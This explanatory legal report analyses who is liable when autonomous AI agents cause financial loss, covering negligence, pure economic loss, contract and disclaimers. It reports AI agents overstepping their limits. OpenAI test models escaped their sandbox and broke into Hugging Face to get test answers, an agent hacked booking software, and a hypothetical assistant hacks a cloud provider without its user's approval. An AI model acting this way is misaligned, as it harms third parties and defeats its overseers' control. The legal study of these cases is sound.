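# Who is liable when a sponsored autonomous agent causes financial harm

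## The parties, the kinds of loss and the legal terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a trading account, a browser or a digital wallet. Agents now buy shares, pay for goods and move cryptocurrency with money that people or companies let them use. When an agent loses that money, or costs somebody else money, a court may have to decide who owes compensation: the company that built the underlying model, the one that set the agent running, or whoever paid for it. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. Lawyers are therefore mostly working out the answers from older rules about contracts, careless conduct, employees and defective goods.

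### What a trading agent does and who stands behind it

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood, which has about 27 million funded customers, launched "agentic trading" and a credit card that agents can use, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). At launch the agents could trade only shares.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer first connects an agent that runs on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude, then opens a separate account for it. The agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate one. The customer gives it an instruction in plain words, such as to buy $100 of a share every time the price falls by 2% or more in a day. The agent then works in a loop. It collects prices and news, the model picks an action, the agent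 sends an order, and the result feeds into the next round. Customers can review each order before it goes out, or tell the agent to skip that step, in which case they learn of a trade from an alert afterwards.

Even this simple arrangement involves several parties. The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on, here OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the person or company that sets the agent running, gives it goals and access, and can change or stop it. The funder supplies the money the agent spends or trades with, whether as donor, lender, shareholder, partner or token holder. A Robinhood customer is both deployer and funder. Other companies provide tools and platforms, such as the broker and the cloud host.

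Legal writing on AI tends to leave out the funder. In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how English law applies to unintended harm in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose earlier statements courts have cited. Whittaker, a member of their expert group, lists the parties they recognise as data providers, model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. A shorter list in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* includes the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Neither list includes anyone simply for funding the agent. This is a serious omission in markets, where the money often determines the scale of the harm, since an agent with $300 in its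 wallet cannot give away $450,000.

The word "sponsor" can obscure the difference between deploying an agent and funding it, because a sponsor may do either or both. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that do business over blockchains, uses the word for an agent's human creator or operator. Under one of the models it offers, the sponsor is fully liable for what the agent does. In everyday speech, though, a sponsor is someone who gives money to a football team and has no say in how it plays. An operator can cap the size of orders, read the logs and switch the agent off. An investor who bought shares in the operator's company may be unable to do any of this, and may not even know that the agent exists. A rule that "the sponsor pays" could therefore fall on a funder who could not have prevented the loss, or on an operator who could have prevented it but has no money to cover it.

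### Three kinds of victim

Lavy and colleagues trace civil liability to two broad sources: responsibilities people take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, and responsibilities the law imposes whether or not they agreed, mainly through tort, the law of civil wrongs. Which of the two a victim can use depends largely on how the victim came into contact with the agent.

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, formally define the case where the victim is the agent's own sponsor. Let *U* be the value that an agent's owner puts on a state of affairs, *s*₀ the state before the agent acts and *s*′ the state afterwards. The agent has done owner-harm if *U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀) and at least one of its actions was a cause of the change. The harm is direct if the agent is the proximate cause, and indirect if an outsider manipulated the agent into causing it. They define the owner as whoever deploys the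 agent, grants it resources and is accountable for it, so the definition assumes that the deployer and funder are the same person.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, suffered direct owner-harm on 22 February 2026, when Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot he had made, gave away its entire holding of one cryptocurrency instead of a small tip. He told the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it, a social media account and access to trading tools. Strangers then created a token, a tradable digital coin, in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time to people who begged from it online.

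Then its session crashed, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent rebuilt its habits from old transcripts but did not recover its record of holding 5% of the token supply, which it had never written to a file. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat a sick uncle, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, found 52 million tokens and sent them all. Pash at first suspected an attack but found none, and gave the cause as "a two-hundred-character limit on a tool name".

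Estimates of the loss differ. Pash puts it at about $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) and Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* give about $250,000. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because the market for them was thin. The publicity also set off a burst of trading that paid fees into the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the day. A court asked to award compensation would have to choose among these figures and decide whose loss it was, since Pash supplied the $50,000 but strangers supplied the tokens.

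When a sponsor loses money, who bears the loss usually depends on the contract, and under the contract it is usually the sponsor. Robinhood's terms include the sentence "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Finder reviewed the disclosures of five retail platforms that launched trading agents in 2026 (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The American insurance scheme for brokerage accounts replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, up to $500,000 per customer, but it does not cover a trade that the customer never intended.

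A counterparty is someone who dealt with the agent, for example by selling to it or taking the other side of its trade. Counterparties often have a contract with the deployer and can sue under it. They also had a chance, though a slim one on an anonymous exchange, to protect themselves by checking whom they were dealing with or refusing the deal. A court may count their failure to do so against them.

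Strangers had no such chance. Axios recounts a small incident in Australia that had a victim of each kind. A user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. The booking business had at least opened its system to customers and their software, while the customer who lost the place had never dealt with the agent.

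The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a far larger case. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including one it had not released, had broken into the platform during an internal test of hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests and had run them in an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI, the models went to extreme lengths to pursue a narrow testing goal.

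The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. Much of that is expense without injury or property damage, which comes close to what lawyers call pure economic loss, and courts are more reluctant to compensate it.

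OpenAI had trained the models, run them and paid for the run, so one company filled all three roles. But the victim, Hugging Face, could not at first have named a defendant. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but still did not know whose model was behind them. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement five days later.

The breach led to a lawsuit by a nonprofit, not by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's unfair competition law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The nonprofit asked for an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from accessing computers without permission or causing its agents to do so. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop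 its AI agents hacking again*).

### Why nobody can sue the agent, and what a claimant must prove

A defendant has to be a legal person, which means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and owe debts in its own name. An AI agent is neither. The money in its wallet legally belongs to someone else, so a judgment against the agent would give the victim nothing to collect. English lawyers also conclude that a deployer cannot shift the blame onto the software. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, a law firm's note on the Hugging Face breach, predicts that judges will not be persuaded by the defence that "the AI did it" and will ask the usual questions about duty, foreseeability and care. Lotz notes that a 2025 California law similarly stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A claimant still needs a ground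 for holding the defendant liable.

Negligence is the most common ground for liability outside contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. With a trading agent, the relevant questions would include whether the deployer had tested it before giving it money or had capped the size of its orders. A deployer who took every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence, even if the loss is large.

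Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The claimant must still connect the harm to the defendant, for example by showing that a defect in the defendant's product caused it, but good testing is not a defense. One of the main disputes in the field is whether AI companies should be strictly liable or liable only for negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American judges who regard AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

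Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer is liable in this way for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the test is whether the employer controls how the work is done and not only its result. A deployer's control over an agent can look very similar. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and Lavy and colleagues conclude that in English law nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. A company can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses one.

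Damages are the money that a court orders a defendant to pay, normally enough to put the claimant where they would have been if the wrong had not happened. (Damage, in the singular, is the harm itself.) The claimant can collect only what the defendant is able to pay, and lawyers describe a defendant too poor to pay as "judgment-proof".

### A small company with a trading agent

Suppose a funder puts $2m into a small company for 40% of its shares. The company licenses a model from a developer and runs a trading agent on it, which makes the company the deployer. Both the company and the funder could fairly call themselves the agent's sponsor, but only the company runs the agent and can switch it off.

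The agent loses $0.5m in bad trades. It also places false orders, which it cancels before anyone can accept them. These orders distort prices, and other traders lose $3m by dealing at those prices. Finally, the agent breaks into a data supplier's systems and does $1m of damage there. The company has no contract with the supplier.

| What the agent did | Loss | Who bears it at first |
|---|---|---|
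| Bad trades | $0.5m | The company, and the funder through the value of its shares |
| False orders | $3m | Other traders: counterparties if they traded with the agent, strangers if they traded with someone else |
| Break-in | $1m | The data supplier, a stranger |

The harm comes to $4.5m. Nobody outside the company has a claim for the first $500,000, but its loss leaves the company with less to pay those who do have claims. The company now has $1.7m to meet $4m of outside claims. If it paid out all of this in proportion to the claims, each claimant would receive 42.5 cents per dollar lost. The victims bear the remaining $2.3m unless a court can make the funder or the developer pay.

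## Why lost money is harder to recover than an injury

In the example, false orders cost other traders $3m. An English or American court would probably reject a negligence claim from those traders, even if they proved that the company was careless with its agent. Their loss is pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. Courts in both countries generally refuse to compensate such a loss when the defendant was merely careless.

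Gómez and Ruiz (2002) illustrate the rule with two workers who each lose a month's wages because of someone else's carelessness. The worker who was injured can claim the wages from the careless person, but the worker whose employer's building was destroyed can claim nothing.

### The cases behind the rule

Denning (1972), in *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd*, set a limit on claims for lost money in English law. Contractors digging up a road in Birmingham cut the power cable to a steel factory, which lost electricity for 14 hours. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that batch. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it had no power to melt. The contractors admitted carelessness. The Court of Appeal made them pay £768 but not the £1,767, because the loss on the later batches did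 not result from damage to anything the factory owned.

Denning openly called this a policy choice. He reasoned that most people put up with power cuts or insure against them, and that a court could hardly check thousands of small claims for lost business. He also thought it better to spread the losses across a whole community than to make one contractor bear them all. His colleague Edmund Davies dissented, arguing that the £1,767 loss was as direct and foreseeable as the £400 loss, and that courts compensate physical damage even though it can also ruin a defendant.

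The best-known statement of the rule's purpose comes from a New York case, *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931). Accountants had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1.07m when it was insolvent, having failed to check an entry for $706,843 of invented sales. They supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders, but not which lenders. One lender relied on a copy, lost money and won about $187,000 from a jury. Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but the court threw out the negligence claim. Otherwise, he wrote, one blunder might bring "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed a new trial on the fraud claim.

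Cardozo contrasted the accountants with public weighers who had certified the wrong weight for a shipment of beans. The weighers were liable because they had prepared the certificate for one known buyer and one sale. An agent's false orders are much more like the accountants' balance sheet, because they reach everyone who watches the price.

American product liability has a similar rule. *East River Steamship Corp. et al. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (Blackmun, 1986) concerned defective turbines on four oil tankers. The turbines had damaged only themselves, and the companies chartering the ships wanted more than $8m for repairs and lost income. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself. A commercial buyer can take out insurance or negotiate a warranty at a higher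 price. Blackmun also called foreseeability "an inadequate brake" on claims, because if the charterers could recover, so might the companies that hired the ships from them, then those companies' customers, and so on.

*East River* is a ruling on maritime law, and it left open whether a claim for economic loss alone could ever succeed there. But most states that had considered defective products on land already took a similar approach. In 1997 Breyer, writing for the same court, limited the rule by holding that equipment a ship's first owner had added was "other property", so the rule did not bar claims for damage to it. In the example, a claim for the $0.5m of bad trades looks like a complaint that a product worked badly, so on Blackmun's reasoning the company would have to rely on its contract with the developer. The EU's new product liability directive also omits pure economic loss from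 its list of recoverable damage.

Courts still apply the rule. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, a 2019 decision of California's highest court, Cuéllar rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a nearby gas leak. One of his reasons was insurance. A shop can estimate and insure its own takings, but an insurer can hardly price a policy that covers an industrial firm against the lost takings of a whole district. The rule is not universal. France does not recognise pure economic loss as a separate category, according to Bussani, Palmer and Parisi in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*.

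### How much of the $3m is a cost to society

William Bishop gave the rule an economic defence in 1982. As Gómez and Ruiz explain it, one person's loss is often another's gain. Suppose a careless builder blocks the road to a shop. The shop loses sales, but its customers may buy the same goods from a competitor, so society loses little beyond the cost of repairing the road. If the builder had to pay for the shop's lost profits, they would pay for more harm than society suffered, and would then spend too much on precautions or take on too little work.

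The same reasoning applies to the false orders. Suppose they push a share price up from $10.00 to $10.30, and other traders buy 10 million shares before it falls back. The buyers overpay by $3m and the sellers receive $3m more than they otherwise would have, so in this example the whole $3m is a transfer.

The real costs lie mostly outside the $3m. Some people trade at the false price who should not have, and others miss trades that would have benefited them. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times, protect themselves by quoting worse prices. That is partly another transfer, from their customers to them, but it also discourages useful trades. Exchanges and brokers spend money on detecting false orders, and investors who no longer trust the market may leave it. Suppose all of this comes to $0.4m. Then:

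social cost = losses − gains + real costs = $3m − $3m + $0.4m = $0.4m

Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year of such an episode, and the company could prevent it by hiring a reviewer for $150,000. If the company is liable for $3m, the reviewer saves it $300,000 a year on average and is worth hiring, but saves society only $40,000 a year. If the company is liable for nothing, it has no financial reason to install even a $10,000 automatic check that would also prevent the episode. By Bishop's logic, damages should therefore be $0.4m, but the rule sets them at zero.

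Bussani and colleagues propose to close this gap by compensating economic loss only to the extent that it is also a loss to society. That would be hard in a market, because most of the people who bear the $0.4m did not overpay.

The argument is also weaker when whoever causes the harm profits from it. Theft is a transfer too, but if thieves could keep what they took, they would steal more and owners would spend more on locks. The same is true of false orders when the agent profits from them. Gómez and Ruiz add that the argument, applied consistently, would probably deny lost wages even to an injured worker. Bishop himself was less sweeping than this outline suggests. In *The Economic Loss Problem*, Rizzo (1982) called Bishop's article important but so heavily qualified that its basic thrust could be very unclear. The argument is strongest where an agent distorts a price by accident and its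 deployer gains nothing.

### Ways round the rule

The main exception is for defendants who took on responsibility for the claimant's finances. English courts trace it to *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1964 case about a bank that gave a careless credit reference. The bank escaped liability only because it had disclaimed responsibility. Cuéllar explains that California has a comparable exception for claimants who were the intended beneficiaries of a transaction the defendant mishandled.

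Neither exception requires intent. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* gives the example of a trade that loses money after an AI system wrongly predicts a price. To recover the loss, the trader would need a special relationship in which the defendant had assumed responsibility. A developer may assume responsibility without meaning to. Supplying software updates could support such a duty, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*.

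If a chatbot made the false statement, a court would look for carelessness in the human decisions behind it, such as how the company designed, tested and deployed the system, according to Slaughter and May. A business would probably be responsible for a chatbot on its own website, but someone who only passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably would not be.

A claim in deceit requires that the defendant made a false statement without believing it, intending others to act on it. A trader might argue that each order was such a statement because it implied a genuine wish to trade. A claim for market manipulation would fit the facts better. In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act lets anyone who bought or sold a security at a manipulated price sue a person who wilfully took part in the manipulation, even if the two never dealt with each other. English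 law offers no equivalent claim for damages, although the regulator can ask a court to order repayment.

Conversion means treating someone else's property as one's own. The defendant must intend to deal with the property but need not know who owns it, so an honest mistake is no defence. English judges have confined conversion to physical objects since a House of Lords ruling in 2007. A 2025 Act confirmed that digital assets such as crypto tokens can be property, but did not say whether an owner can sue for their conversion. American courts have been more flexible. For example, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over an internet domain name in 2003.

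Computer misuse laws matter most to victims of a break-in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims for purely financial losses, usually of at least $5,000, but the defendant must have intended the unauthorised access. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, so it is of little use against the developer. The crimes in Britain's Computer Misuse Act require the offender to know that the access was unauthorised, and the Act gives victims no express right to damages.

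| Claim | State of mind required | Who might use it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | Carelessness | Probably nobody, since the company assumed no responsibility to the market |
| Deceit | Knowledge that the statement was false, or recklessness, plus intent that others act on it | Traders who relied on the orders |
| Market manipulation (US) | Wilful participation, with the purpose of making others trade | Anyone who traded at the distorted price |
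| Conversion | Intent to deal with the property | Nobody, unless the agent took tokens or other property |
| Computer misuse (US) | Intentional unauthorised access | The data supplier |

### Whose intent counts when an agent acted

The law normally treats the intentions of people who act for a company as the company's own. If a human trader places orders intending to cancel them, a court can usually attribute that intent to the employer. An AI agent has no intent in law that a court could attribute to the company, so the claimant has to show that a human had the intent.

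Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 contract dispute over a program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The judges asked what the programmer had known. That approach worked because the program was deterministic, meaning it always responded to the same input in the same way. An agent told to "make money" may place false orders that no one at the company had thought of. The Hugging Face intrusion raised the same difficulty because, as Penningtons note, it took place without direct human instruction. OpenAI's staff had intended the models to attack targets in a test, which is different from intending them to break into another company.

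Slaughter and May report that liability for deceit would require a person who knew enough about the range of statements the AI might make and intended others to act on them, or who was reckless about their truth. A manager who saw thousands of cancelled orders in the logs and left the agent running could be reckless. Liability is harder to establish if the manager never opened the logs, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to check them.

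*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an agent's autonomy shields the people behind it by making it harder to show what they intended or could have foreseen. It proposes that courts use the agent's own behaviour as evidence, treating its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent and its safety design as a proxy for care. Courts would then trace both back to the developers, deployers and users who shaped them. This could help where someone had rewarded an agent for moving prices. It would help less in the example, because an agent's persistence in seeking profit does not show that anyone wanted it to deceive the market. A court that inferred intent from persistence alone would in effect be imposing strict liability.

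English lawyers have less guidance here than on negligence, because the statement by Lavy and colleagues leaves out deliberate harm. Whittaker notes that it also leaves out the economic torts and competition claims.

### Ruinous claims, or no remedy

The rule's defenders can point out that one faulty agent may affect everyone who trades a popular share. A small deployer could face claims many times larger than its profits, and no insurer could sensibly price the risk in advance, so useful trading firms might leave the market. Professional traders can spread their investments and set limits on the prices they accept. Over many trades, someone who loses from one accidental distortion will often gain from another.

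Critics of the rule against purely financial claims can reply that it excludes most of the harm market agents are likely to do, because these agents hardly ever injure anyone physically. The exceptions do not solve this problem, since the traders in the example cannot recover for carelessness alone, and the claims that would suit them require an intent that perhaps no human had. A company is liable if it employs a human to place false orders, but it may not be if it carelessly lets software place them. Gómez and Ruiz also think the fear of endless claims is exaggerated, because many economic loss cases involve a single claimant and courts now handle large class actions. Denning's worry about false claims is weaker here too, because exchange records show who traded, when and at what price.

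The critics are right about careless deployers whose agents manipulate prices, though full compensation would be a crude remedy when most of the loss is money that moved to someone else. The defenders have the better case when an agent distorts prices by accident.

When a company cannot pay everyone, the rule also determines which victims get the money. If all $4m of outside claims succeeded, the traders would receive $1.275m of the company's $1.7m and the data supplier would receive $425,000. If the rule bars the traders' claims and the supplier can prove its own, perhaps as damage to property, the supplier collects its full $1m. The company keeps the remaining $700,000, and the funder's 40% share of that is worth $280,000.

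## The view that contract and negligence law are enough

Many lawyers think courts can use existing law to handle the losses that AI agents cause. Contracts would settle who bears a loss among people who dealt with each other, and negligence law would cover most other losses. Two groups of lawyers, one in England and one in Singapore, set out versions of this view in 2026.

Lavy and colleagues set out the English version of this view in a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The 130-page statement does not bind the courts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, said it would make the law more predictable, according to the Law Gazette. Lavy and colleagues see no need for a separate AI liability regime because English judges have often fitted older rules to new technology, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). They find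 "no conceptual reason why the law of negligence cannot be applied" to AI failures, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened the other group. The group had more than 20 members from law firms, universities, government and industry, including employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their discussions. Their position was more cautious than the English one. Most of them thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases, though judges might have to adapt the rules. They also expected claimants to have serious difficulty proving what had gone wrong.

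The English authors think it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by an agent acting by itself, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the passage in full. The outcome would depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

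Freshfields places this passage in the statement's discussion of causation. By that stage of a negligence claim, the claimant must already have shown that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it. The passage therefore doesn't describe strict liability with one exception, though it looks that way when read alone. The authors accept that when nobody was at fault, in most cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning with the victim.

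### How an agent's deals bind its deployer

Lavy and colleagues expect contracts to be the main way of dividing losses among the companies that build and use an AI system. Whittaker notes, however, that Lavy and colleagues do not address how an AI system makes a contract.

American law addressed contracts made by software before AI agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the act, two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is normally bound by the result. A federal statute from 2000 adds the condition that the program's action be legally attributable to that person.

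If a company tells its agent to buy laptops and the agent pays too much, the company almost certainly owes the price. It is less clear whether the company owes the price if the agent buys a car instead. IMDA observes that courts can "look through" an agent to the person who instructed it while it follows instructions, but that this becomes difficult when the agent departs from them.

The best-known case on a program that made a terrible deal is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and the supply of offers shrank over the next six days. Because few offers remained, the exchange's software treated two customers who had borrowed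 ether, a cryptocurrency, as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. A director had programmed a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

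The court held, by four to one, that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority found that a contract was formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although neither side knew about it at the time. A court can undo a contract if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of that.

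B2C2's director did not meet this test. He had chosen the default price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm in highly unusual conditions. A person who discovered an error later and left the program running to profit from it would meet the test. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's director had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let the trades be reversed.

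*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count when a party contracts through a non-deterministic AI system. If a language-model agent sells shares at an absurd price, the majority's test, applied literally, would usually let the deployer keep the money. Mance's test avoids this result because it depends on the trade itself, although IMDA warns that judging commercial reasonableness after the event would make deals less certain. His approach seems better for language-model agents, at least when the price is wildly wrong and the other side can return the money without harm.

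Companies can also avoid the problem by agreement. IMDA gives the example of a business whose agents buy goods all week while a human reviews the purchases only at the end. The business could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week.

### What the terms of use leave to the customer

In practice, the stronger party usually writes the contract. The broker Robinhood, for example, leaves the trading risk with its customers and states in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents they connect to their accounts.

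Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, quotes a Robinhood spokesperson who called customers "solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. The quoted phrase fits poorly when a customer has only linked ChatGPT to a brokerage account. The spokesperson also said that Robinhood's support team can review exactly what a customer asked for and what the agent did. A customer's lawyer might use this to argue that Robinhood has more oversight than its terms suggest.

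Software companies disclaim responsibility too. Coinbase publishes AgentKit, a set of tools for giving agents cryptocurrency wallets, under a standard open-source licence. Under the licence, the software comes "as is" and users are responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose.

In the United States, federal rules limit how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised electronic payment, and a bank cannot remove this protection by contract. But a payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer had given access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear whether an AI agent would be treated like such a person.

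A firm that builds an application on another company's model may have to accept liability to its customers while the model's developer refuses any liability to the firm. A&O Shearman call this the "squeezed middle". In the running example, the small trading company could be in much the same position if its licence protects the model's developer.

In England and Singapore, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. A business must also put the terms it relies on in the contract. Quoine had broadly disclaimed responsibility for its users' losses and posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". It lost because the court found no term in the contract that entitled it to cancel.

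More importantly, a disclaimer normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Robinhood's terms can make customers bear their own trading losses, but they cannot stop a stranger from suing. Some of the Singapore lawyers feared that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk, but they did not agree on where this should stop.

### The assistant that hacked a cloud provider

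IMDA's group invented a case to see how negligence would work for strangers. It resembles the Australian incident with the fitness class. Alice uses a personal assistant, an agent that Company Y built on another company's model. Z, a cloud provider, stores a document that contains her card details. She has told the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

One day Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack causes more downtime and costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep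 and the class might soon be full.

The victims must first show that someone owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by the companies or Alice could foreseeably harm them. But Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship, and Y had none with Z or Z's customers. If Y owed them a duty, it might owe one to the whole world. The victims could answer that companies like Y intend their products for large-scale use and keep updating them to fix weaknesses. English law would add another obstacle, because most of these losses are purely financial. Singapore's courts apply the same basic test to financial and physical loss, which gives them more room to find a duty.

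Next, the victims must show that someone fell short of the required standard. IMDA starts from what each party could control:

| Party | What reasonable care might require | Difficulty for a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions, guarding against illegal acts, disclosing known weaknesses | A general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all |
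| Provider of the browser tool | Blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Testing whether the agent takes unsafe actions, adding controls for human approval | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Setting limits and monitoring the agent | She did set limits, and constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |
| Z (as a claimant) | Protecting its own systems | It met the industry standard |

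The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", which would probably protect her from liability. The company in the trading example would face a higher standard because it trades professionally and chose what its agent could access.

The lawyers disagreed more about the model's developer. Some would expect the developer to deal only with general risks, such as false output or leaked data, and leave the risks of a particular use to the deployer. Others thought the developer had the most control over the model and should do more. Freshfields report that the English authors lean towards the first view. They consider careless users and developers of narrow applications more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model that someone used in an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested way.

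Even if the victims prove that Y tested the agent badly, they must still show that the bad testing caused their loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the carelessness. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that the agent would have ignored a better-worded instruction too. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its decision. Some of the Singapore lawyers thought it might be impossible to discover what had gone wrong inside an agent, while others replied that courts deal with technical evidence all the time.

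English law has several ways to help a claimant prove causation. A court can draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep records, and experts can rerun a scenario with different safeguards to see whether the agent behaves differently, according to A&O Shearman. If several careless parties contributed to a single harm, the claimant may only need to show that each made a material contribution. Mishcon de Reya explain that judges developed this approach in areas such as industrial disease, and that the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. These methods would help in Alice's case, but all of them depend on first finding someone who was careless.

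If the claim succeeds but the victim was also at fault, the court can reduce the damages. For example, if Z had left its servers badly protected and the court put a quarter of the responsibility on Z, the court would cut a $1m award to $750,000.

### Whether anyone could foresee the hack

Finally, the loss must not be too remote from the carelessness. In the Singapore case, the defendant could argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to hack a cloud provider. Whether this defeats the claim depends on what exactly the defendant had to foresee.

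Some legal writers think unpredictability defeats negligence claims. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) reports that Karnow doubted the traditional American rules of negligence and strict liability could cope with truly autonomous robots. Both rely on foreseeability, and in his view a complex robot in a complex environment does things that nobody can foresee in the way the law requires.

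A related argument treats the agent's decision as a break in the chain of causation. If a criminal stabs someone, the knife's manufacturer is not normally liable, because the criminal made an independent choice. An agent's decision to hack a server looks similar. According to Freshfields, Lavy and colleagues treat the two cases differently because the criminal can be held responsible for the stabbing, whereas if an agent's decision broke the chain, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

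Defenders of existing law also argue that Karnow asks for too much foresight. A defendant must foresee the type of harm, but generally not how it happens. IMDA cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 Scottish case in which workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not.

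IMDA applies this to a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The deployer might not have foreseen theft, but it would have foreseen that the agent could cause financial losses, so the theft would not necessarily be too remote.

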